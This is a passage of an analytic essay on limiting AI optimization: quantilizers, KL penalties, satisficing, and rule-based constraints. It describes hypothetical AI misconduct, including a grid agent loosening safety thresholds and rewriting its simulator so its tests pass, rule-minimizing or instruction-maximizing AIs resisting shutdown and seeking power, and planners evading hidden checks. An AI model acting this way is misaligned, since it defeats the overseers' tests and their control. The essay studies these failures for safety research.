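A quantilizer uses a score, a default distribution over actions, and a number *q* between 0 and 1. The default might be the probability that a person would take each action. The agent ranks the actions by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a share *q* of the default probability. Then it picks one of them at random, in proportion to their default probabilities. With *q* = 0.1, it picks from the top tenth of the default distribution, ranked by score. With *q* = 1, it imitates the default, and as *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over the actions with nonzero default probability.

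Let *D*(*a*) be the default probability of an action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the quantilizer's probability of choosing it. The actions that survive the cut have a total default probability of *q*, so dividing by *q* makes their probabilities add up to 1. For every action, then,

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q*.

Let *h*(*a*) be the harm an action does that the score fails to register, and suppose *h*(*a*) is never negative. Then

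expected harm = Σ *Q*(*a*) · *h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) · Σ *D*(*a*) · *h*(*a*),

and the last sum is the expected harm of the default. On average, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 does at most ten times as much harm as the default, and one with *q* = 0.01 at most a hundred times as much. The proof makes no assumption about the score, so the bound would hold even if an enemy had written it.

Taylor also proved that, in this setting, no other method offers a better guarantee. If an agent multiplies the probability of some action by more than 1/*q*, all the harm might lie in that action. Among agents that respect this cap, the quantilizer gets the highest score, because it raises the probabilities of the top actions as far as the cap allows and drops the rest. *Explained simply quantilizers*, a forum discussion, calls this theorem the important part of Taylor's work and mentions that drawing *N* actions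 from the default and taking the best is simpler and almost as good. That method has the same kind of bound, since an action's chance of turning up in *N* draws is at most *N* times its default probability.

A Boltzmann optimizer has no such cap. At the railway junction, where a crash had a default probability of 1%, it could earn people just under 0.82 at its best strength. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.34 keeps only two settings, the crash (1%) and both trains straight (33%), so it crashes the trains once in 34 runs and earns people 0.87 on average. If the default probability of a crash were one in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would crash the trains once in 100,000 runs, however much its score favoured crashing.

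### A thousand plans

Suppose an agent chooses among 1,000 plans, all equally likely by default. It scores 999 of them correctly, and their true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The other plan is a disaster that the agent mistakenly gives the top score. The table shows the average true value of the plans chosen by agents of different strengths.

| Agent | Disaster costs 10 | Disaster costs 1,000 |
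|---|---|---|
| Random choice (*q* = 1) | 0.49 | −0.50 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 0.84 | −9.1 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | −0.10 | −99 |
| Maximizer | −10 | −1,000 |

The quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 keeps 100 plans: the disaster and the best 99 of the others, which are worth 0.951 on average. If the disaster is worth −10, the quantilizer's expected value is (99 × 0.951 − 10)/100, or about 0.84. This is much better than random choice, and also better than the maximizer, which picks the disaster every time and gets −10.

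If the disaster loses 1,000 points, the same quantilizer still does far better than the maximizer but much worse than random choice, because it picks the disaster once in a hundred runs instead of once in a thousand. Better ordinary plans can add only about half a point, while the expected loss from picking the disaster more often grows with the size of the disaster. The 0.1-quantilizer beats random choice only if the disaster loses less than about 49 points. If the loss exceeds about 500 points, every quantilizer does worse than random choice.

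So the protection depends on how safe the default is. Ten times a tiny harm may be acceptable, but a default that leads to ruin once in a thousand runs is already dangerous, and selection increases that danger.

The bound also assumes that any part of an action's value that the score misses is a harm. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens without that assumption. In a factory, for example, some workers might repair dangerous faults while others cause them, with roughly no net effect. If the score counts only recorded output, a quantilizer may copy the workers who cause faults and drop the ones who repair them. Carey proved that if actions can be arbitrarily better or worse than their scores, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If actions can be much better than their scores but only worse by a limited amount, the best guarantee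 comes from either imitating or maximizing, not from a quantilizer in between.

Carey also tested approximate quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with human demonstrations and a misleading score. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forward without falling, but its score measured how far it leaned forward. The agent trained to maximize this score leaned forward and fell over. In another, a car had to leave a valley quickly, but its score was higher the farther right it was. The maximizing agent stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line. The third was a pinball game in which an agent could trap the ball between bumpers and score indefinitely.

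The quantilizers did better than the maximizing agents on all three tasks. But they clearly did better than imitating people only on the hopping task, with *q* = 0.01, and did somewhat worse on the other two. Pinball was the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. Some of the shortfall against imitation may be due to approximation, because Carey trained neural networks on the better demonstrations and could not sample the true top fraction. Even so, the experiments are better evidence for staying close to human behaviour than for quantilizing in particular.

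### Choosing the limit from evidence

A designer still has to choose *q*. In January 2023 Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher who used to work at MIRI, proposed basing the choice on how reliable the proxy has proved to be. (He has since said that most of his writing from before mid-2023 no longer reflects his views on how difficult alignment is.) People judge the true value of some ordinary plans kept out of training, and comparing their judgments with the proxy's scores gives an upper limit on the proxy's average error. Selection can multiply that average by at most 1/*q*, for the same reason that it can multiply harm by at most 1/*q*. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest value in the worst case that the evidence allows.

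In the simplest version, the evidence is a limit *k* on the average size of the error under the default. The true value of the chosen plans is then at least their average score minus *k*/*q*. With a thousand plans the average score of the top fraction is about 1 − *q*/2, so the guaranteed value is about

1 − *q*/2 − *k*/*q*,

which is highest when *q* = √(2*k*). If the disaster costs 10, the score is wrong by 11 on one plan in a thousand, so *k* = 0.011 and the formula gives *q* ≈ 0.15. That happens to be the best possible choice of *q* in the example, and it earns 0.85. If the disaster costs 1,000, *k* is about 1 and the formula gives a *q* above 1, which means that the agent should just imitate the default. In neither case does the designer need to know which plan is the bad one.

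Gillen's full proposal replaces the single score with a probability distribution over what people might value. The best policy then isn't always a quantilizer, because it avoids the very top plans when their estimated value is too uncertain.

*k* is hard to measure. A sample of 100 plans would miss the disaster nine times out of ten, and the score would then look perfect. To be 95% sure that disastrous plans make up less than a thousandth of the default, testers would have to judge about 3,000 plans correctly and find no disasters. Bounds from learning theory don't require a separate sample, but they tend to be loose. Gillen cites one that limits a digit-recognition network's error to about 16%, when the estimated true error was 1.8%. In the formula above, a bound nine times too high makes the guaranteed value fall three times as far short of 1. Designers would be tempted to loosen such a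 cautious limit, especially if the agent had behaved well so far.

In *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (2025), Gillen proposes testing plans against hidden checks instead of limiting the strength of the search. Designers describe what they want in many overlapping ways and show the planner only some of the descriptions. If an agent is told to put hot coffee on someone's desk within five minutes, the hidden checks might require that the building's energy use stays normal, that nobody hears loud noises, and that the number of people in the house does not change. A plan that passes checks it was not designed to pass is less likely to exploit a loophole.

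This works only while the planner doesn't know about the checks, since a clever planner would otherwise try to get around them. Designers can also spoil the test by rewriting the goal until some plan passes. Gillen therefore suggests making the agent's goal conditional, so that it pursues the stated goal if that goal is correctly specified and otherwise shuts down. To find out which applies, the agent simulates a planner that expects its plan to go ahead untested, then runs the hidden checks on that plan. The agent also values shutting down more than continuing, so that if it manages to rig the test, it will rig it in favour of shutdown. The scheme depends on the simulated planner not knowing about the test, which Gillen thinks is feasible but has not shown.

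A commenter objected that people want AI systems to find surprising solutions, and that a surprising solution looks like an exploit until somebody decides whether they like it. Gillen answered that an exploit takes advantage of a difference between the stated goal and the real one, so checks that test only for things people truly want should not block good surprises. This is right in principle, but one of his own checks for the coffee task is that the agent uses the kettle in the kitchen. That check is a guess about how someone would make coffee, and a better method might fail it.

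The proposal is weak evidence for the strength explanation because it allows a powerful search and some of its conditions apply to the plan itself. For example, it bans building tiny machines that copy themselves, which is a rule on acts.

### When a penalty for unusual behaviour fails

Developers of language models already use a form of soft optimization. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on people's judgements and then train the language model to score well on it. To limit how far the language model drifts, they subtract a penalty from the reward proportional to its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, much the same trade-off that Marklund and colleagues analyze. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail if errors in the reward have a heavy tail. Some policies then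 achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence, yet are no more useful than the original model.

Suppose the chance that an ordinary answer scores above *t* is 1/*t*³. A modified model gives an answer that scores above a million once in 10,000 times, and otherwise behaves as before. This makes such answers a hundred trillion times as likely and raises the average reward by more than 100, but the model's KL divergence from the original is only about 0.003. KL divergence averages the logarithms of these multipliers, weighting each by how often the new model gives the answer, so even an enormous increase in an answer's probability adds little to the divergence if the answer remains rare. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could not make any answer more than ten times as likely.

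Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" to mean that none of the optimization benefits people, not that it leads to a disaster, though it could also do harm if the rare answers are harmful enough. They prove that bad policies can score well under the penalty, but not that training would find them. They think it is more likely that reward and divergence would both grow.

Heavy tails can still cause problems for quantilizers. An agent that picks at random from all options above a rising threshold, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's model, is a quantilizer with a shrinking *q*. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is independent of true value and has a much heavier tail, the expected true value eventually returns to the default average as *q* shrinks. The quantilizer's cap still limits the harm, but the agent has accepted a looser cap without gaining any expected true value.

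If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise the true value achieved as far as one likes. But independence is a demanding condition. Suppose the score is exact for very good and very bad options but noisy for mediocre ones. Even if the noise is light-tailed and averages zero, the highest scores may go almost entirely to mediocre options whose scores the noise inflated.

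Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using tens of thousands of random or generated texts, and found that the rewards were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. A model that produced the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would raise its average reward by a few hundredths at a KL divergence of more than 13, so the low-divergence exploit in the theorem was not available. But Gao and colleagues had found in earlier experiments that optimizing hard against a small reward model eventually lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors in practice depend on true value, so the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked so well.

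An obvious remedy is to cap the reward, which removes the heavy tail. This is sensible if very high rewards are probably mistakes. But a share-trading agent's real profits and losses have heavy tails. If its rewards were capped at both ends, it would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### What restraint costs

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting the amount of optimization as a safeguard is probably not worth the lost capability, because a general limit makes the agent worse at all planning, including the planning people want. The report describes agents with short planning horizons as more promising, and cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which short-sighted training combined with approval feedback avoided multi-step exploits.

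How much usefulness an agent loses by optimizing weakly depends on how far the task lies beyond default behaviour. If the default is human behaviour, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.001 is roughly as capable as the best person in a thousand, which would be valuable in many jobs. Marklund and colleagues' proof that a little optimization can beat none also suggests that a mild limit needn't make an agent useless. But to find a plan that people would come up with only once in a billion attempts, the agent needs a *q* of about one in a billion. The bound then allows a billion times the default harm, so it guarantees almost nothing.

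Long tasks make this worse. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and the agent applies *q* = 0.1 at each one. No single step looks odd, because each is among the top tenth of things a person might do. But the whole sequence may be up to 10²⁰ times more likely under the agent than it was by default. An agent that runs a business might take out a loan, then buy a competitor, then hire a lobbyist, always choosing the ordinary option that gains it the most influence. Few people would make all of those choices in a row. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers also behave badly in repeated games.

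The natural fix is to apply *q* to the whole plan. If an agent with *q* = 0.1 spreads its factor of ten evenly over 20 steps, it can make each step only about 12% more likely than a person would. This keeps the guarantee but leaves little room for improvement. Applying *q* to whole plans is also hard to compute, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. Gillen proposes building a plan piece by piece, accounting for how each choice changes the probability of the others, which works if the agent has a good model of whole plans.

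### Aiming for enough

A quantilizer still prefers a higher score. Herbert Simon described a different kind of restraint, which he called satisficing: an agent has an aspiration level and settles for anything that reaches it. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a simple version in which an agent chooses repeatedly among a few actions and values each one at

(share of past trials) × (average reward − aspiration level).

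While no action reaches the level, every value is negative, and rarely tried actions look best because their small share of the trials shrinks the shortfall. The agent therefore explores until an action reaches the level, then sticks with that action because its value is positive. If no action can reach the level, the satisficer keeps trying unfamiliar actions, and in a world with many more options it could well come across an error in its score.

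A satisficer that aims for *at least* some amount can still take the maximum. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* by letting the target have an upper limit. A user gives the agent a set of acceptable values for several quantities, for example ten pieces of fruit at no more than one euro each. The agent works out which totals are still achievable after each possible action, then randomizes between actions so that the expected totals fall within the set. If the target is 50 and an action it has freely chosen would lead to 70, the agent might take that action a third of the time and otherwise take one that leads to 40. It carries the remaining target forward to the next step.

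In the thousand-plan example, an agent that picked at random among plans scoring between 0.75 and 0.85 would score about 0.8 on average and never pick the disaster, however bad it was. Its advantage over the quantilizer depends on the disaster being wrongly given a top score. If the disaster scored 0.8 instead, this agent would pick it about once in a hundred runs, while the maximizer would avoid it altogether. Aspirations remove the pull towards extreme scores, but a plan with an ordinary score can still be wrongly scored.

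Dima and colleagues acknowledge that a target alone leaves many ways to behave badly. Their guarantee covers only expected totals, so an agent could meet a target of 50 on average by gambling between 0 and 100. They suggest using the agent's remaining freedom to favour steadier results, behaviour close to a default policy, and situations in which a malfunctioning agent could not badly disrupt its surroundings. They advise against minimizing any of these risk measures outright, because that would reintroduce extreme optimization.

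*Aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction*, which describes the wider research project, expresses the hope that such criteria, for example how much an agent changes its environment or how novel its behaviour is, can be useful without reference to particular human values. The project had no firm conclusions at that stage. It also set aside whether the agent might get another system to maximize on its behalf.

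*Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) combines satisficing with an explicit prohibition. When its agent can't meet all its goals, it lowers its aspirations, but never below a fixed minimum for each goal, which a veto enforces. Even if this agent proved safe, that would not show that satisficing alone was enough, because the agent also follows a rule.

### Where does a safe default come from?

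*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. Randomness can protect people because the rotten apple is unlikely to be picked. If half of the top-scoring apples are rotten, a random choice among them offers little protection.

Power may be rotten in this way, because it helps with so many goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows that decision rules that can be pointed at different goals tend to favour power for most goals when power leaves more options open. The analysis covers quantilizers as well as maximizers. A designer therefore can't rely on an arbitrary default, such as one that treats all plans as equally likely. The default has to make dangerous plans rare even among plans that score well.

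MIRI gives the example of an AI system meant to reduce cancer that could do so by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness. If the quantilizer's default is human behaviour, and the plan is bizarre by that standard, the quantilizer is unlikely to choose it, even if it scores highly. But the plan is bizarre partly because people think it is wrong to kill patients. The agent has no rule against killing, but it seems to benefit from the rules of the people it imitates.

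Defenders of the strength explanation can reply that a default can be safe without any rules against harm. Marklund and colleagues' untrained robot is harmless because it falls over and lies there. But a quantilizer over the robot's random movements would need an extremely small *q* to do anything useful, and would then lose its safety guarantee. A mild limit can therefore give safe and useful results only if the default is already both safe and competent, and competent behaviour is rarely safe by accident.

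So limited strength does protect people from a flawed score, and the proof needs no rules. It limits how much worse than the default an agent can be, but not how bad the default is. If the default comes from people, that depends partly on their rules and characters. If two quantilizers had the same score and the same *q*, but one was based on honest accountants and the other on equally skilled embezzlers, the bound would be much lower for the first, even though both were equally limited in strength.

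Using human behaviour as the default also raises practical problems. A language model trained to predict human writing is an obvious source, but some of that writing is by swindlers. A contributor to Forethought's newsletter says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. If people behave well partly because others can push back, records of their behaviour give little guidance for an agent with much greater power, since hardly anyone has had that much.

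## Do rules still protect when the agent searches hard?

A quantilizer gets some of its safety from the rules followed by the people it imitates. The railway junction that Cross and colleagues describe can illustrate what a rule does without a limit on optimization strength. The controller still uses its flawed score, which gives a crash 1.0 and two straight runs 0.9, but it discards any setting that a rule forbids before it compares the rest.

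The table shows the expected human value under different rules as strength *k* rises. It uses the Boltzmann formula and the same default as before (1% for the crash and 33% for each safe setting), rescaled to the settings each rule permits.

| Rule | *k* = 0 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Never turn both trains | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Never turn the first train | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
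| Never turn the first train alone | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Never send both trains straight | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.00 |

The rule against turning both trains prevents the crash, so the agent gets closer to the best setting as its optimization strength grows. A ban on turning the first train is too broad, since that train can turn safely on its own, but it protects people just as well because it also prevents the crash.

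A rule against turning the first train alone forbids only a harmless delay. With this rule, the agent at *k* = 50 crashes the trains 82% of the time, as often as it would with no rule. But at *k* = 0 the agent scores higher with this rule than with the correct one (0.79 against 0.67), because the rule removes the safe setting that people like least. Designers who tested both rules on a weak agent would therefore pick the wrong one.

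Banning the agent from sending both trains straight is worse than having no rule. The ban leaves only needless turns as alternatives to the crash, and the crash becomes more likely than the better of these turns at about *k* = 12. With no rule, the crash becomes more likely than the straight run only at about *k* = 35.

A rule's protection therefore depends on which options it gets wrong. For a strong optimizer to cause a disaster here, its score must overrate a terrible option and its rule must fail to forbid that option. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) gives a reason to hope that these errors will seldom coincide. Suppose an AI concludes that it should kill millions of people. Either people would want this, or the AI's values are wrong. If the first has a one-in-a-billion chance and the second a one-in-a-hundred chance, wrong values are ten million times more likely. A ban on mass killing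 will hardly ever block something that people want. Designers can be much more confident about a few terrible acts than about how to score everything else.

Barrington thinks such a ban would also help if the AI's score were correct. An AI that maximizes wellbeing might want to replace humans with beings that turn resources into happiness more efficiently. Its designers could try to make it believe that humans are worth more, but a good learner might discover that this is false, or draw strange conclusions from it. A ban doesn't require the AI to believe anything false. But it has to be well drafted, since a ban on killing might lead an AI to make people so miserable that they take their own lives.

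### The nearest unblocked strategy

Designers can check every setting when there are only four, but in a richer world a forbidden plan usually has similar plans that achieve the same thing. Marklund and colleagues imagine a software agent that runs an energy grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes, which could lead to a catastrophic blackout.

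The grid's operators could forbid both tricks. But the agent would still score higher with fewer shutdowns, so it might average the sensor readings over a longer period, which would hide dangerous spikes. In this nearest unblocked neighbour problem, also called the nearest unblocked strategy, the agent moves to the most similar plan that the rule allows. Companies do much the same when a new tax law closes one loophole and they restructure to use the next. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch a failure once they know about it. But there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance.

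Patching can also give false comfort. After each new rule, the agent may behave well for months only because it has not yet found another way around the rules, and it finds one when it becomes more capable.

A rule that works for people might fail for an agent that considers far more plans. Suppose one plan in a hundred is dangerous, and a rule catches 99.9% of the dangerous ones. If a person thinks of four plans, a dangerous plan gets past the rule about once in 25,000 decisions. If an agent generates a million plans, about 10,000 will be dangerous, and a rule with the same accuracy will miss about ten of them. If dangerous plans tend to score highest, perhaps because they bring power, the agent will almost certainly choose one of those ten.

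The agent's goal matters as much as the number of plans. Searching hard defeats the rule when dangerous plans provide what the agent is searching for. If dangerous plans scored no better than safe ones, the permitted plan the agent scored highest would be dangerous only about once in 100,000 decisions.

Carlsmith points out that this problem can arise even when the rule has no mistake in it. The usual argument implies that, if there are enough routes to power, even an AI whose scruples match the highest human ideals will find a route that violates none of those scruples.

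### Filters, penalties and totals

So far the rule has been a filter, which removes options before the agent compares the rest. But "don't break the rule" can enter a choice in other ways. Let *g*(*x*) be the agent's score for an option *x*, and let *v*(*x*) be 1 if *x* breaks the rule and 0 if it does not. The agent might choose:

- **Filter:** the option with the highest *g*(*x*) among those with *v*(*x*) = 0.
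- **Penalty:** the option with the highest *g*(*x*) − *w* · *v*(*x*), where *w* is the weight of the rule.
- **Total:** the option that leads to the lowest expected number of violations over the agent's whole future.

Barrington sketches a filter made from two trained modules. A maximizer proposes acts, and a vetoer blocks those too likely to violate a duty. Barrington expects the maximizer to learn which proposals the vetoer blocks and stop making them. But it would also learn which bad proposals the vetoer lets through, since those earn reward too. Barrington acknowledges that such an AI would be motivated to look for loopholes in its duties.

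With a penalty, the outcome depends on the size of *w*. At the junction, the agent overrates the crash so much that it scores 0.1 higher than the straight run. With a penalty of 0.05 for crashing, a crash still becomes as likely as a straight run, but at twice the strength. With a penalty of 0.2, crashes become rarer as *k* rises. So the penalty has to be larger than the advantage that the error gives the bad option, and designers may not know how large that advantage is. If scores have no upper limit, the agent may overrate some plan by enough to outweigh any fixed penalty.

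Even so, Carlsmith's best guess is that rules for AI should have finite weight. One reason *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives is that people would probably want an AI to lie if the stakes were high enough. The weight also has to be set well, because the attractions of power will outweigh a rule that is too weak, while a rule that is too strong will make the AI so afraid of breaking it that it becomes useless. Carlsmith is less sure about a ban on killing everyone and taking over the world, where it may be fine to accept all the downsides of an absolute rule.

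Minimizing total violations turns a rule into a goal, even though it looks like a stricter way to follow the rule. Like the lie-minimizer, the agent ranks whole futures by how many violations they contain and picks the best one it can reach. It therefore has a reason to care about who might retrain it, what people might ask of it, and whether anyone could force it to lie. Power over those people would help it keep the total down.

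An agent that cared only about its own violations could avoid them by switching itself off. The philosopher D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, gives two reasons why this may not happen. First, the agent might regard a retrained version of itself as its future self, or feel responsible for a successor as a parent does for a child. Switching itself off would then not end the violations it cares about, because the later system would go on committing them. Second, designers might have made the agent unable to switch itself off because earlier systems did so too readily.

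Making an AI maximize how often it follows a rule is also dangerous when the rule is to follow instructions. An AI that tried to maximize the number of instructions it ever followed would resist being shut down, because it couldn't follow any more afterward. Carlsmith wants an AI that follows its current instruction, even if that instruction is to shut down and it will never follow another.

A designer can't stop an agent from reading a rule as a duty to minimize its total violations over time just by choosing the right words. As D'Alessandro notes, a duty to "ensure" that one does not kill innocent people might mean refusing to kill now, or acting now to kill as few as possible over a lifetime. Several philosophers defend a version of the second reading, on which people should violate a few rights today if that is the only way to stop themselves from violating more tomorrow.

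### A small chance of breaking the rule

Even a filter is hard to apply when an agent is unsure whether an act would break the rule. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier. An absolute rule forbids intentionally killing an innocent person, but nobody knows for sure whether the skier is causing the avalanche on purpose. To apply the rule, an agent has to decide how likely the skier's innocence must be before the rule forbids shooting.

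Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that there are serious problems with every way of setting how likely a violation must be before a rule applies. If any chance is enough, the rule forbids almost everything, since nearly anything a person does might break a promise they have forgotten. If the violation must be certain, the rule will hardly ever apply. A threshold between these extremes can permit each of two acts while forbidding the pair. Suppose the rule forbids more than a 5% chance of killing an innocent person, and two skiers on different slopes each have a 4% chance of being innocent. The rule permits shooting either one, but it forbids shooting both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is nearly 8%.

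Courts face the same difficulty. If judges convict only people who are 99% likely to be guilty, 10,000 convictions will include about 100 innocent people. A society that sets up such courts knows it will punish the innocent, which absolutists say one must never knowingly do.

One response is to apply the rule only to intended harms, since people can at least know what they intend. Huemer doubts that anyone can be completely certain even of that. This narrower rule would also be a poor one for an AI, because it would permit terrible side effects, such as a blackout that the software agent in charge of the grid causes without intending to.

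Each of Huemer's answers would be more dangerous in a strong optimizer. One answer is a rule that applies at any chance of a violation and takes priority over everything else. This rule produces the obsession that Carlsmith fears, because two plans will almost never carry exactly the same risk. The agent will always choose the safer plan, even if the difference is one in a trillion and the other plan is far more useful. It will also seek more resources to reduce the risk further, so it has the same motive for power as an agent that minimizes total violations.

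A threshold instead lets the agent divide a large risk into small ones. If the rule forbids any act with more than a 1% chance of killing somebody, the agent can perform a hundred acts with a 0.9% chance each. Every act obeys the rule, but together they have about a 60% chance of killing somebody. Most people would never think of doing this on purpose, but an agent that searches widely will find the trick if it helps with its goal.

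In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch defend thresholds by arguing that a constraint protects each person separately. On their view, the risk to one skier does not add to the risk to the other, so shooting both can be permissible. This may well be right about what people owe each other, but it is not much use as a safeguard for AI, because an agent could impose a 0.9% risk of death on each of a million people without crossing the threshold for any of them, and about 9,000 would die.

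Barrington proposes a different method, in which the agent estimates how seriously each act is expected to violate its duties, rounds the result, and uses its ordinary goals to choose among acts that tie. Suppose it rounds to the nearest tenth of a death. If driving to the shops carries a 1% chance of killing one person, the expected harm rounds to zero and the agent may drive. A 1% chance of killing a billion people amounts to ten million expected deaths, so an act with that risk stays forbidden. The agent can also judge which of two forbidden acts is worse. D'Alessandro stresses that it must be able to do this, since an AI that had to choose between a thousand deaths and human extinction must not treat them as equally forbidden. To stop an agent from splitting a large risk into small ones that each round to zero, Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the agent has already taken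 some risks.

With rounding, an agent can be right to do something that it should not do if it checked the facts first, whatever it found. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the bullet is in the first chamber, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will let many other people die. If the bullet is anywhere else, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and nobody else is in danger. The 1% chance of killing Amber rounds to zero, so Ronnie should pull the trigger. But if he looked and found the bullet in the first chamber, he would have to refrain, and if he found it anywhere else, he would have no reason to shoot. Barrington finds this acceptable, but it gives an AI that can choose what to investigate a reason not to check whether a plan would break its rules.

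Constraints are still useful under risk, because a filter with a sensible threshold would stop an agent from doing things that are obviously likely to kill people. But if actions beyond the threshold would better serve the agent's goal, it will tend to choose actions that are only just permitted.

### The inputs an AI actually meets

Carlsmith's main reply to such worries is that an AI's rules only have to work on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, meaning situations in which it has a real opportunity to escape human control or seize power. His essay is partly a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect training to produce AIs with strange, inhuman drives. Carlsmith finds this plausible, but thinks it shows only that such an AI will behave oddly in some situations. The book's conclusion requires the AI to seek power in the dangerous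 ones.

His comparison with recognizing cats applies here too. People can doctor a photograph so that a computer misidentifies a cat that any human would recognize, which suggests that the computer does not classify cats as humans do. But it may still be reliable enough on ordinary photographs it has never seen.

Carlsmith's plan has four parts. Developers train the AI to follow instructions in situations where it could not successfully go rogue, and they make sure it is not just pretending to behave well. They study how its behaviour carries over to new situations until they have good grounds for trusting it in dangerous ones. They also write instructions that rule out going rogue. He is fairly optimistic about the instructions, because people can identify many of the worst acts in advance and other AIs can help look for gaps. He thinks carrying good behaviour over to dangerous situations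 could be much harder, and he wants many experiments on it.

The comparison with photographs works best when nothing is looking for the classifier's mistakes. Ordinary photographs are not chosen to fool it, but a strong search for plans that serve a goal and pass a rule may select exactly the plans that the rule misjudges. Such plans are more like the doctored images. An AI's inputs also include the plans it thinks of, so a more capable AI tests its rules on harder cases even if its surroundings stay the same.

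Carlsmith's optimism also relies on people restricting an AI's routes to power, and the earlier numerical example shows how much this could help. With 10,000 dangerous plans available, a rule that catches 99.9% of them will almost certainly miss at least one. If better security leaves only ten workable plans, the same rule will catch all ten 99% of the time. This is a good argument for combining rules with outside controls.

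He has another answer that relies less on outside controls. If an AI has its own goal of making money and honesty only restrains it, a flaw in its honesty can let it do harm in pursuit of that goal. But if the AI tries to make money only because someone told it to, a flaw in how it follows instructions may also weaken its pursuit of money, leaving it less useful but not rogue. This is more promising than adding prohibitions, because the goal comes from the rule and the rule doesn't have to restrain it. It doesn't cover every flaw, though, since an AI could take the instruction to make money very seriously and still misunderstand the instruction to obey the law.

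### When the rules work as intended

D'Alessandro also argues that some respectable moral theories could make a powerful AI dangerous even if it followed them correctly. Many deontologists, for example, believe that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. Anyone brought into existence will feel both pain and pleasure, so this principle seems to imply that having a child is wrong unless the pleasure is dramatically greater.

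An AI that reached this conclusion might only refuse to help people have children. Most deontologists think rules govern a person's own acts, and D'Alessandro accepts that an AI with this view presumably wouldn't kill everyone to stop them from reproducing. But if it also wanted to minimize its own future violations, and expected people to use it to settle other galaxies, it might disable ten billion humans to avoid helping to create 10²³ or more. A more scrupulous AI might try to persuade people to stop having children. If it were extremely persuasive, it might only need to convince a few leaders.

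Other theories cause different problems. Some philosophers deny that harms to different people add up, so that a million deaths are no worse than one. One proposal on this view is to choose whom to save by a weighted lottery. D'Alessandro calculates that an AI using this lottery would choose human extinction over the loss of half the population one time in three.

The natural remedy is to add safety rules that override the moral theory. D'Alessandro questions whether an AI could coherently follow both if its theory requires it to discourage people from having children and its safety rules forbid this. That objection seems weak if the safety rules are a filter, since the AI can choose the act its theory ranks highest among those the rules allow. He also objects that absolute rules work badly under risk, and a filter doesn't solve that problem.

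D'Alessandro's examples count most heavily against giving an AI a complete moral theory and letting it act on the conclusions. An AI that follows instructions and refuses a short list of terrible acts doesn't need an opinion about whether people should have children. D'Alessandro claims only that moral rules are not enough to guarantee safety, not that every set of them would be unsafe.

He also observes that people who hold these theories are seldom dangerous. If a principle recommended human extinction, most of them would decide that something was wrong with the principle. They have common sense and doubts, and other people would object, but an AI might follow the principle anyway. Writers who prefer virtues to rules hope that an agent could have that kind of judgement as part of its character, without needing a rule for every case.

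## Can an agent act on virtues without maximizing them?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) distinguishes three schools of moral thought by the reason each gives for helping someone who plainly needs it. A utilitarian will say that helping does the most for people's wellbeing, a deontologist that a moral rule requires it, and a virtue ethicist that it would be charitable or benevolent. For an AI designer, the first answer suggests a goal and the second a rule, and a strong search can exploit errors in both. The third differs only if the agent can do what is kind without trying to bring about as much kindness as possible, which would be another goal.

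Critics pressed MacDermott on this point because an agent that cares about virtue seems to have the usual reason to seek power. He distinguishes agents that work to secure their future virtue from agents that are simply virtuous now, and describes how each would behave, but he doesn't explain what would make an agent the second kind. He admitted that both were conceivable, and that he first needed an argument for expecting virtue-driven AI at all. One critic liked the idea of virtuous AI but thought designers would have to define virtue very precisely to keep the agent from reverting to maximizing its target.

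The first kind of agent could do terrible things. Peli Grietzer, whose essay in The Gradient contains the most detailed reply to the challenge, imagines an AI that aims to be as nice and as transparent as possible over its lifetime. Dealing with humans sometimes forces it to choose between niceness and transparency, so it kills all humans and replaces them with beings who never force that choice.

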